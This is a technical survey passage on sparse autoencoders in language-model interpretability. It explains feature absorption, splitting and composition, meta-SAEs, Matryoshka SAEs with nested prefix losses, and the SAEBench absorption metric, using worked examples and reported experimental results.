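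The larger dictionary can now distinguish the two names. But a researcher who looked only at which latents fire on "Lily" would find no sign that the model treats it as a female name, because that information has moved into the decoder direction of the "Lily" latent, where it is much harder to notice. The example was hand-picked and the model is tiny, so this illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

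### Composition

Sparsity can also merge features when neither is a special case of the other. For example, an SAE may learn a single "red triangle" latent even though most red things are not triangles and most triangles are not red. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition.

Suppose 10% of pictures contain red and 10% contain a triangle, independently, so 1% contain both. With one latent for each feature, L0 is 0.20. Adding a latent for red triangles, and keeping the other two off when it fires, lowers L0 to 0.19. This composition requires an extra latent, unlike absorption in the two-feature case, so it becomes more favorable as the dictionary grows. If every picture has one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, an SAE can describe it using 20 latents with two active, or using 100 latents, one per combination, with only one active.

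Because of splitting, absorption and composition, enlarging a dictionary does more than add features. Bussmann and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent mostly the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely. Meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on another SAE's decoder directions, can break some of these latents into parts.

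### Probing, steering and circuits

A probe built on one or a few latents will miss the absorbed cases. This matters more when the latent is supposed to detect bias or deception, the examples Chanin and colleagues give, than when it detects first letters. The missed cases are also hard to find, because researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the text on which it fires most strongly, and this reveals mistaken firings but not missing ones. Since larger dictionaries tend to give latents to common concepts first, the missed cases may well involve common words.

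A linear probe on the raw activations avoids the problem, as it did in the first-letter test. But it needs labelled examples of the concept, and much of the appeal of SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody has labelled.

Steering means changing the model's behaviour by turning latents up or down. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter the model gives for a word by zeroing the latent for the true letter and activating the latent for another letter, chosen at random. In the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9, this had a substantial effect on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since zeroing an "S" latent that is already inactive on "short" does nothing, though other flaws in the latents could contribute. Editing worked better in SAEs with 16,384 latents than in those with 65,536.

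Circuit analysis traces how latents influence one another as the model produces an answer. If the model has a single rule that depends on whether a name is female, an SAE with separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" may represent that rule as a long list of links, one for each name, which complicates the analysis. Switching off the general latent would also understate how much the rule matters, because the rule would still apply to names with their own latents.

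## Meta-sparse autoencoders that decompose latents, 2024 to 2025

In 2024, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and colleagues looked for ways to tell which latents in a large dictionary represent new concepts and which rework the contents of a smaller dictionary. They moved latents from large SAEs into small ones and trained meta-SAEs to break a large SAE's latents into simpler parts.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

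In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask (2024) took two SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. They added latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one, one at a time, and measured the squared reconstruction error. If the error fell, the new latent had supplied something the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the smaller SAE probably represented that content already, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

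The result depended largely on how similar the latent's decoder direction was to its nearest neighbour in the small SAE:

| Highest cosine similarity to any latent in the small SAE | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

A cut-off of 0.7 therefore predicts the direction of the effect for about 80% of the latents. It works better for novel latents than for reconstruction latents, nearly a third of which also lowered the error. For two *Gemma Scope* SAEs, however, a cut-off of 0.4 worked better.

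One novel latent fires on "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the small SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3, and the small SAE's error is noticeably higher on the tokens where this latent fires. Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the small SAE's error by almost 10%, roughly half the gap between the two SAEs, but increased the number of active latents per token.

Two SAEs of the same size also differ somewhat because training starts from random weights, so a latent might look novel by chance. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues checked for this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which expanded this work. They found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 in another SAE of the same size. Only 57% of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE had such a match in the smaller SAE, so most of the difference comes from size.

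Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE rather than be added alongside them. Bussmann and Leask linked every pair of latents with a similarity above 0.7 and swapped each linked group as a whole. Most individual swaps raised the error but also lowered L0. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups, they could turn one SAE into the next larger one step by step.

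### Training an SAE on decoder directions

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". This is what composition would produce. To find the parts, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, treated each decoder direction of a trained SAE as a data point and trained a second, much smaller SAE on those points. It approximates each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ as

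$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{m}_j$$

where $\mathbf{m}_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, and the strengths $a_{ij}$ are mostly zero. The meta-SAE never processes any text. Researchers interpret a meta-latent by looking at which of the original latents it is active on.

The original SAE had 49,152 latents and was trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE was trained on the decoder directions of those latents, each a vector of 768 numbers. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used the BatchTopK rule with an average of four active meta-latents per direction. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

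The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Bussmann and colleagues compared its meta-latents with the most similar latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents:

| Concept | Strength in the meta-SAE | Cosine similarity of the matching latent in the smaller SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Astronomy | 0.25 | 0.30 |
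| Germany and German words | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | none in the top six |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | none in the top six |

If the six meta-latent directions were perpendicular and had length one, these strengths would account for about 37% of the Einstein direction's squared length, so the list probably leaves out much of the latent. Other decompositions match the concept less closely. The latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, but Californian cities look more like an association than a part of the concept. Bussmann and colleagues call some of their examples slightly cherry-picked. The most frequent meta-latent, active on 2% of the original latents, had no clear meaning.

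For a broader test, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of latents and meta-latents. The model was then shown the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 random latents, where guessing would give 20%. This is decent evidence that the meta-latents carry information about meaning. But the four wrong options were chosen at random, so a broad hint such as "sport" would often be enough to identify the right one.

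Meta-SAEs can also describe feature splitting. Bussmann and colleagues trained one meta-SAE on the decoder directions of eight SAEs of different sizes. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, the "talk" latent split into seven, including one for "talk" as a noun and one for "talk" at the start of a sentence. The split latents they list all kept the talking meta-latent, and most added others, such as one for verbs used as nouns. The researchers suspect that the training setup partly produces this pattern, because latents that recur across several SAE sizes appear more often in the meta-SAE's training data and so tend to get their own meta-latent.

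### Composite latents or related directions

Bussmann and colleagues argue that sparsity makes composite latents likely. References to Einstein always involve Germany and physics, so the Einstein latent can include the directions for both, much as the "short" latent included the direction for the letter S. On this view, a latent can have one clear meaning and still combine several things that the model represents separately.

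The decomposition doesn't establish this on its own. Suppose the model represents "German", "scientist" and "famous" as separate features with directions $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{f}$, and the SAE has merged them into one latent with direction $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{f}$. Now suppose instead that the model has a single Einstein feature, whose direction is also $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{f}$ because related concepts ended up close together. The meta-SAE receives the same vector in both cases, so it produces the same decomposition.

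If the 49,152 directions were random, four meta-latents per direction could explain only a small part of their variance, so a figure of 55% is strong evidence that the directions share structure. This could be because latents merge several features, or because of curved geometry, where a group of latents jointly covers a curve or surface that no single latent captures. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* reports the latter in an SAE that the company trained on synthetic shapes such as spheres and Möbius strips. Latents for neighbouring points on a curve could share a component without being built from separate features.

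A commenter on the meta-SAE post objected that a small, lossy meta-SAE might succeed even on an ideal SAE, if ignoring some rare properties barely increased its error. One of the researchers replied that an ideal SAE would have no structure relating its latents, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, though he was unsure whether such an SAE was possible or desirable. Under this definition, if a model places related concepts in similar directions, an SAE that copied those directions faithfully would not be ideal.

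There is some evidence that the components are not just a quirk of training on decoder directions. Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar directions from ordinary SAEs of about the same size and retrained the encoder. The meta-SAE then performed only slightly worse, which supports the view that combinations of a small SAE's latents can approximate a large SAE's latents. The relationships between latents were less consistent across the two methods. Bussmann and colleagues linked large-SAE latents that shared a meta-latent, and separately linked those that resembled the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE, but only 29% of the links coincided.

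They do not claim to have found the true units of the model's computation. A meta-SAE may also learn common combinations of simpler parts, and a meta-SAE as large as the original SAE would learn the same latents again. They also say the "Einstein" latent may be more than the sum of its meta-latents and may be the more useful unit for some purposes.

### Editing facts about cities

If a latent is composite, changing one of its parts should change some of the model's behaviour without affecting the rest. Bussmann and colleagues tested this on facts GPT-2 Small had learned about the country, language, continent and currency of Tokyo, Paris and Cairo.

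They first replaced the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent, which moved all four attributes to those of Paris. Then they rebuilt the Tokyo latent from its meta-latents, leaving out three (city references, names starting with T, and references to Japan) and adding one from Paris, for features of Romance-language words. The table shows the log-probability of Tokyo's answer minus that of Paris's answer, so a positive number means that the model still prefers the answer for Tokyo:

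| Attribute | No edit | Whole latent replaced | Meta-latents edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 5.8 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| Language | 6.8 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Continent | 2.4 | −1.3 | 1.2 |
| Currency | 3.8 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

The edited model places Tokyo in Japan and in Asia but gives its language as French and its currency as the euro. The edit is more selective than replacing the whole latent, but it still weakened the facts it was meant to preserve. "Japan" went from more than 300 times as likely as "France" to less than 3 times as likely.

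The researchers found this edit by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and some combinations of attributes never worked. Adding a meta-latent for words ending in "-us" could make the model place Tokyo in France, which they could not satisfactorily explain. They did not measure whether the edits damaged the model otherwise. GPT-2 Small was too weak to write the answers itself, so they compared the probabilities of words it was very unlikely to produce. The experiment shows that meta-latents can sometimes separate effects that a single latent combines, but it is too small to show that they usually do.

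*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a more systematic test for ordinary latents. For each prompt, the researchers keep or remove different subsets of latents, hold the rest of the activation fixed, and check whether the joint effect on the model equals the sum of the separate effects. The two can differ because later layers can make the effects reinforce or suppress one another. Running the same test on meta-latents would give better evidence about their role in the model than measuring the share of variance they explain.

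### Whether any dictionary size is canonical

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). Contrary to Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, they conclude that no single dictionary size yields such a set, because small SAEs miss concepts and large ones contain composite latents.

The case against completeness is stronger than the case against atomicity, because adding the missing latents measurably improved reconstruction, while the latter depends on reading decomposable latents as composite. The experiments covered only two language models and dictionaries of at most 98,304 latents, so a canonical set could still exist at a much larger size, although the pressure towards composition gives little reason to expect one.

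The latents an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights, which is another reason to doubt uniqueness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in those weights. With 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. The unshared latents were often interpretable, so a single run probably misses many meaningful ones. The 30% overlap is far below the 94% that Leask and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, but the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ.

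No one dictionary size was best across practical tasks either. Leask and colleagues trained classifiers that used only the best latent on eight datasets, and the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. On a test of removing one concept without harming others, scores tended to fall as the dictionary grew, though not steadily.

### Decomposing after training or constraining it

A meta-SAE can be added to any finished SAE at little cost, because its training set is only as large as the dictionary. It also gives a way to recover general concepts that specific latents have absorbed. If latent $i$ fires with strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, the total strength of meta-latent $j$ on that token is

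$$g_j(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, a_{ij}$$

The "German" meta-latent then gets a contribution from the Einstein latent, even if the SAE's own Germany latent is inactive. However, the sum is only as accurate as the decomposition, and the GPT-2 meta-SAE left 45% of the variance in the decoder directions unexplained. The original SAE is also unchanged, so the same latents fire on the same tokens.

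The alternative is to change the SAE's training. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained a meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalized the main SAE for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE could reconstruct easily. The penalty on latent $i$ is

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and close to 0 for a poor one. The two SAEs take turns, with the main one moving its directions away from what the meta-SAE has learned and the meta-SAE then catching up.

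On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents, the best setting lowered the average correlation between latents' firings by 7.5% and raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. Compared with four other ordinary SAEs that Levinson reports, the reduction in correlation is only about 2%. A language model's ability to recognise a latent's firings from a written description improved by 7.6% on average, but only 51.6% of individual latents did better than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", and the new one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". Raising the penalty further made the correlations worse. Levinson attributes this to forcing apart directions that reflect real structure in the data. He accepts that some decomposable latents, such as one for Einstein, may be a good use of a place in the dictionary.

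Other papers have used decomposition mainly for measurement. The Matryoshka paper by Bussmann and colleagues uses meta-SAEs to compare how much structure the latents share in Matryoshka and BatchTopK dictionaries. *Tree SAE* (2026) measures composition more simply, as the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour.

Matryoshka SAEs instead constrain training through their nested prefixes. A general latent in an early prefix has to fire on the special cases too, at least when the prefix has no specific latent for them. Researchers can also cut the finished dictionary at several sizes, but they must choose those sizes before training a new SAE, whereas a meta-SAE works with existing dictionaries.

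## The nested prefix loss of Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, December 2024

In December 2024, two groups independently described SAEs in which the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct activations without the rest. Both called them Matryoshka SAEs and posted their work on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Noa Nabeshima posted first, with experiments on artificial data and the TinyStories model. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) posted *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* about a week later, with experiments on Gemma 2 2B. They credit Tom White with first suggesting that they apply Matryoshka representations to SAEs.

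Before the second post appeared, Bussmann commented on Nabeshima's post that he had been working on something very similar, that absorption fell sharply on Gemma too, and that he would like to collaborate. Their joint paper came out at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. Bussmann and Nabeshima are joint first authors, and they settled the order by coin flip. The other two authors are Neel Nanda and Adam Karvonen, who had helped run the benchmarks for the second post. Leask is an author of the December post only.

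The two versions used different models and sparsity rules, so the drop in absorption probably doesn't come from a quirk of one training script.

### An error for every prefix

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a list of prefix lengths that ends with the full dictionary size. The reconstruction from the first $m$ latents is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

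and Bussmann and colleagues minimise the sum of the errors over all the lengths in the list:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The symbols have the same meanings as in an ordinary SAE, and every prefix uses the same constant vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. Gao and colleagues introduced the last term, which has weight $\alpha$, to get dead latents firing again. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only the full dictionary size, this is the loss of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

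A latent affects the reconstruction error of every prefix that includes it. For their main experiments, Bussmann and colleagues used prefix lengths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents therefore affect all five errors, while the last 34,816, more than half of the dictionary, affect only one. If a latent's direction is perpendicular to the others and it reduces a prefix's average squared error by 0.1, it lowers the total loss by 0.5 in the first group and by 0.1 in the last. Minimizing the loss therefore favors putting the most useful latents first.

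All the prefixes share one encoder and one decoder, so a latent has the same activation and decoder direction in every prefix that contains it. For example, a "female words" latent in the first group can't fire on "Lily" in the small prefix without also firing in the full dictionary. If it doesn't fire, the small prefix has no "Lily" latent to use instead.

### One training step

The extra errors need little extra machinery, because each prefix's reconstruction is the previous one plus a few more latents. With the settings above and an average of 40 active latents per token, a step works as follows:

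1. Encode a batch of 2,048 activations once, which gives 65,536 non-negative numbers for each.
2. Apply BatchTopK to the whole dictionary. It keeps the largest 81,920 of the batch's 134 million values and sets the rest to zero.
3. Start each reconstruction at $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, add the contributions of latents 1 to 2,048, and record the squared error.
4. Add the contributions of latents 2,049 to 6,144 to the same running total and record the error again. Do the same for the three remaining groups.
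5. Add up the five errors and the term for dead latents, and adjust the weights to lower the sum.

After the last group, the running total is the reconstruction an ordinary SAE would produce. Nabeshima's code also reuses work between prefixes, because a naive version would run the whole SAE ten times per batch.

The second step sets one budget of active latents for the whole dictionary, so more active latents in one group leave fewer for the others. In the December post by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, the SAE had 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32. The first 2,304 latents accounted for about 22 of the 32 and the last 18,432 for about 3. The average latent therefore fired on about one token in 105 in the first group and about one in 6,000 in the last. The researchers left open whether a separate budget for each group would work better.

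During training, BatchTopK can zero out a latent's activation because latents in another group fire more strongly on the same batch. After training, a fixed threshold replaces BatchTopK, which removes this dependence. One can then run only the first group or two and get the same activations for those latents as in the full SAE. This is useful when compute is limited or when the early latents already cover what one wants to study.

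### The two-feature example with a one-latent prefix

In the earlier example, the parent feature $\mathbf{p}$ is present in 25% of inputs and the child feature $\mathbf{c}$ in 5%, always together with the parent. Separate latents and absorption both reconstruct every input perfectly, but training an ordinary SAE favors absorption because it has a lower L0.

Now let $\mathcal{M} = \{1, 2\}$, with the parent latent first. The first error term uses the parent latent alone:

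| Input | Share of inputs | Error if the parent latent is silent on the child | Error if it fires on the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 0.05 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.05 |

When both features are present and the parent latent is silent, the one-latent reconstruction is zero and misses both $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, for a squared error of 2. If the parent latent fires, the reconstruction misses only $\mathbf{c}$. The second error term, for the full dictionary, is zero either way. The total error is 0.10 with absorption and 0.05 without, so the nested loss favours a parent latent that fires on every instance of its feature.

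The parent latent could do slightly better still, at about 0.04, if its direction tilted a little towards the child. This tilt is itself a distortion, which researchers later called feature hedging.

In the version with an L1 penalty, each prefix's loss includes a sparsity penalty as well as an error, and the penalty still favors absorption. If decoder directions have length one, the penalties of the two prefixes add up to $0.55\lambda$ with separate latents and about $0.47\lambda$ with absorption. At $\lambda = 0.1$, absorption lowers the penalty by 0.008 but raises the error by 0.05, so the total loss is higher with absorption. A $\lambda$ several times as large could reverse this.

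Small amounts of absorption are harder to prevent. If the child latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the parent direction, and the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ when the child is present, the average error of the one-latent prefix is

$$0.05\,(1 + \delta^2)$$

A small leak barely increases the error. For example, a 10% leak raises it from 0.05 to 0.0505. The saving in penalty grows in proportion to $\delta$, so a small leak can still be worthwhile. BatchTopK doesn't penalize activation strength, so a partial leak saves nothing. Full absorption does free one active latent, which may still outweigh the extra error if that latent can remove more error elsewhere.

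### Why silent latents have to count

A reader of the second post proposed a different loss, which would use only the latents that fire on a given input. If latents 2, 17 and 103 fire, the SAE would first reconstruct the input with latent 2, then with latents 2 and 17, and finally with all three. The reader hoped this would impose an order while being less restrictive.

Bussmann replied that it probably wouldn't stop absorption. Once the "elephant" latent has absorbed the letter E, the "starts with E" latent no longer fires on "elephant", so it isn't on the list for that input and isn't penalized for not firing. In his view, nesting works because the early latents have to reconstruct the input alone, whether or not later ones fire.

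The two-feature example supports his point. On an input with both features, separate latents give an error of 1 after the parent latent and 0 after the child latent. With absorption, only the child latent fires, and the error after it is 0. The proposed loss would average 0.05 for the separate latents and 0 for absorption, so it would favour absorption, which it was meant to prevent.

### When the child comes first

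The argument so far depends on the parent latent sitting in an earlier prefix than the child. That order can reverse, because a rare child with a strong activation can remove more error than its parent.

In the earlier example of such a pair, the parent occurs on 10% of tokens with strength 1 and the child on 2% with strength 5. A one-latent prefix that contains the child's own direction has an average error of 0.10. If the latent's direction combines parent and child, as in absorption, the error falls to about 0.08, because the latent perfectly reconstructs the tokens that have both features. The parent latent then has to go in a later group, and it can stay inactive on tokens where the child is present.

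In this case the nested loss encourages absorption. A commenter on Nabeshima's post raised the same concern with different numbers, but added that language models might never have features like this. Neither December post measured how often such features occur in language models.

### Random and fixed prefixes

Nabeshima drew new prefix lengths for every batch, whereas Bussmann, Leask and Nanda fixed them before training, as Kusupati and colleagues had done for embeddings. The three sets of language-model experiments compare as follows:

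| | Nabeshima | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda | Bussmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Four-layer TinyStories model | Gemma 2 2B, layer 8 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 |
| Dictionary size | About 25,000 | 36,864 | 65,536 |
| Prefixes per batch | Nine random lengths and the full dictionary | Five, each twice as long as the last | Five, from 2,048 to 65,536 |
| Sparsity | Penalty | BatchTopK | BatchTopK |
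| Training tokens | 100 million | 500 million | 500 million |

The random lengths come from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short prefixes but occasionally produces long ones. In the joint paper's toy experiment, its shape parameter is 0.5. Ignoring the upper limit, the chance that a random length exceeds $m$ is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the length halves the chance. Nabeshima always included the full dictionary as the tenth prefix because latents late in the dictionary would otherwise get very little training, the problem that had slowed nested dropout.

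In Nabeshima's language-model runs, the sparsity penalty used a logarithm of the activations instead of their sum. A logarithm grows slowly for strong activations, so it penalizes them relatively little. A controller adjusted the penalty's weight during training to reach a chosen L0. Bussmann relied on BatchTopK for sparsity and set the penalty to zero in all his experiments.

With fixed prefix lengths, the researcher must choose the number and sizes of the groups, a choice Bussmann, Leask and Nanda admit is somewhat arbitrary. With random lengths, any position in the dictionary can be a boundary, so in principle every latent can be forced to work without the ones after it. They suspected that fixed lengths would make training more stable and faster to converge, but had not yet tested this.

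Bussmann and colleagues later compared fixed and random prefix lengths on Gemma and found that random lengths did about as well or slightly worse. They chose fixed lengths for their main experiments and note that random lengths may complicate training on several GPUs.

### Reordering the latents

Nabeshima's original method also sorted the dictionary at every batch. Latents with larger squared activations, weighted by the length of their decoder directions, moved towards the front. This weighted value estimates how much each latent contributes to the reconstruction, and the sorting was meant to make important latents appear consistently in short prefixes. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda did not sort the dictionary and relied on gradient descent to put each latent in a suitable group.

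Nabeshima later withdrew the claim that sorting helps, having found on a second look that the evidence was informal and inspired little confidence. Training without sorting gave a slightly lower FVU at the same L0, solved the toy problem about as often, produced latents that looked reasonable at a quick glance, and needed simpler code.

The evidence against sorting is informal too. Nabeshima recalled that sorting made the early latents match those of small SAEs less well and the middle latents match them better. After looking at a few latents, Nabeshima still weakly preferred the sorted ones. Sorting by contribution would also put a child latent that fires rarely but strongly ahead of its parent.

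### The toy tree

Nabeshima's post and the joint paper both test the method on artificial data, where the true features are known. The features are arranged in a tree, and each can occur only when its parent does, with a set probability. The root feature is always present and is not counted among the features to be found. In Nabeshima's version, each feature has a strength close to 1 and its own direction in a 30-dimensional space, perpendicular to all the others. Each input is the sum of the features present.

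In the version by Bussmann and colleagues, the space had 20 dimensions and both SAEs had 20 latents, one for each feature. They trained the SAEs for 40,000 steps on batches of 200 inputs. The Matryoshka SAE used ten random prefixes, and its loss included a reconstruction error and an L1 penalty for each.

The ordinary SAE showed the absorption that the arithmetic predicts. Parent latents stopped firing when their children fired, and the children's decoder directions contained much of the parent's. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents kept firing whichever children were present, and each latent's direction closely matched one true feature, with only small traces of the others.

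Those traces persisted when Nabeshima included every possible prefix in every batch, so they don't come from the random choice of prefix lengths. Parent latents also fired slightly more strongly when their children were present. Both observations fit the tilt towards the child in the two-feature example.

In Nabeshima's experiments, the Matryoshka SAE found the true features most of the time, but sometimes a few latents, usually just one, got stuck in a bad state. In one of the two runs that used every possible prefix, one of the features had no latent. Neither the post nor the paper gives a failure rate.

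The setting also favours the method. The SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, which nobody can arrange for a language model. In the joint paper, a controller also adjusted the sparsity penalty to steer the Matryoshka SAE towards the true average of 1.23 features per input. An SAE that absorbs its parent features would have a lower L0 than this, so the controller would reduce the penalty and with it some of the incentive to absorb. The paper lists the controller only among the Matryoshka SAE's settings, so it may account for part of the difference from the ordinary SAE. The experiment shows that the nested loss can prevent absorption under good conditions.

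### "Female words" in a dictionary of 25,000

Nabeshima used the small TinyStories SAEs as "reference" SAEs to compare larger dictionaries against. One reference latent, from the 300-latent SAE, represents female words in general and still fires on "Lily" and "Sue".

Nabeshima then trained ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs with about 25,000 latents and looked in each for the latent whose activations correlated best with those of the general latent. At an L0 of 30, the best match in the Matryoshka SAE had a correlation of 0.98, while the one in the ordinary SAE fired only on variants of "she". The Matryoshka SAE also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", so Bussmann and colleagues could cite it as a single dictionary with both the general concept, without the gaps, and the specific names.

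Nabeshima chose this one example because it showed the problem well. For a broader measure, Nabeshima repeated the search for every latent in a reference SAE and averaged the best correlations. The measurements covered the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. For the smaller reference SAEs, the Matryoshka SAE scored higher than an ordinary SAE with the same L0 at most of these locations. The exceptions were the residual stream before the first block and the output of the first attention layer.

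The average shows whether a large dictionary keeps the latents that a small one would learn, but those latents may not match features of the model, because small SAEs have flaws of their own. Nabeshima still found some apparent cases of absorption in the Matryoshka SAEs, though they seemed rarer than in ordinary ones. Weak activations of Matryoshka latents were also sometimes harder to interpret than those of ordinary latents. Nabeshima trained the SAEs on only a third of the TinyStories text and did not know whether more training would fix this.

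### Finding parents and children across sizes

Nabeshima also built a browser that displays latents from reference SAEs of increasing size as a tree, with general latents at the top. To decide whether latent $B$ in a larger SAE is a child of latent $A$ in a smaller one, the method computes the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations on the tokens where $B$ fires. It multiplies the result by the ratio of $B$'s largest activation to $A$'s, which lowers the scores of latents that never fire strongly. A score above 0.6 makes $B$ a child of $A$. The method then looks for the children of $B$ in the next larger SAE, and so on.

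Comparing SAEs of different sizes can reveal links that absorption hides within a single SAE. If a "Lily" latent has fully absorbed the female direction, the general latent in the same SAE does not fire on "Lily", so the score between the two is zero. The general latent in the smaller SAE still fires on "Lily", so its score with the "Lily" latent shows the link.

Some latents scored above 0.6 with several parents, but the browser keeps only the highest-scoring parent, so the trees are simpler than the relationships they summarise. Bussmann and colleagues present the trees as a way to find small sets of latents that may show absorption, and warn against reading them as a full picture of the model's structure.

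### Absorption between neighbouring latents

The nested loss discourages absorption only if some prefix contains the parent latent without the child latent. With fixed prefixes, this never happens for two latents in the same group. If the only prefix in the two-feature example contains both latents, the error is zero with or without absorption, and absorption is the better solution because it has lower L0, as in an ordinary SAE.

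The groups in the Gemma experiments are large, with 2,048 latents in the first and 34,816 in the last. In the TinyStories model, 1,000 latents were enough for "Lily" and "Sue" to get their own latents and leave gaps in the general latent. Gemma has far more concepts to represent, so its first 2,048 latents may well be more general, but nothing in the loss prevents a parent feature and its child from both being in that group. Two related, fairly rare features could easily end up together in the last group.

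Random prefixes reduce the problem but do not remove it. Suppose a dictionary of 25,000 latents is trained with nine random prefix lengths per batch, drawn from the distribution in the toy experiment. If the parent is at position 100 and the child at position 1,000, at least one prefix includes the parent but not the child in nearly half of all batches. If the child is at position 101, this happens in only about one batch in 220, so the loss rarely penalises the parent for not activating.

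Nabeshima suspected that absorption would persist when a child feature occurs about as often as its parent does without it. Their latents contribute similar amounts to the reconstruction, so sorting by contribution would tend to place them side by side. At a quick glance, latents trained with 100 prefixes per batch looked much the same as those trained with ten. A commenter suggested that a mathematical shortcut might make it practical to compute the error for every possible prefix, which would put a boundary between every pair of neighbouring latents.

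## Evidence on absorption and splitting, 2025 to 2026

The main evidence that a nested loss reduces absorption in a real language model comes from Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs on the model's layer 12 residual stream, at L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, each with 65,536 latents and 500 million training tokens. They compared these SAEs with six other designs trained on the same text in the same order: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, ReLU (an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty), Gated SAEs (which determine separately whether a latent fires and how strongly) and P-Annealing (which changes the shape of the sparsity penalty during training).

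At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average and BatchTopK needed three. The splitting result is harder to interpret because some splits, such as the one between capital and lower-case L, are harmless.

### How the absorption score works

The scores come from the shared tests in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which describes eight tests and reports results for more than 200 SAEs. To make the first-letter test work in every layer, *SAEBench* measures how much of the letter's direction each latent supplies, instead of switching latents off as the earlier version did.

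Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the probe's direction for a letter, scaled to length one. Latent $i$ supplies $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}$ of it. Let $M$ be the total from the letter's main latents, meaning those that a probe picks out as representing the letter, and let $A$ be the total from all other latents that push in the same direction. If the main latents supply less of the direction than the activation contains, the score for that token is

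$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

and otherwise it is zero. The final score is the average over the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the activation for "short" contains 10 units of the S direction, the main S latent supplies 2 and the "short" latent supplies 6. The score for that token is then 6/8, or 0.75.

This version catches partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. With the default settings, though, any latent with a positive contribution counts towards $A$, even if it is only slightly similar to the probe, so accidental overlaps can raise the score. The test also no longer shows that the absorbing latent affects the model's answer.

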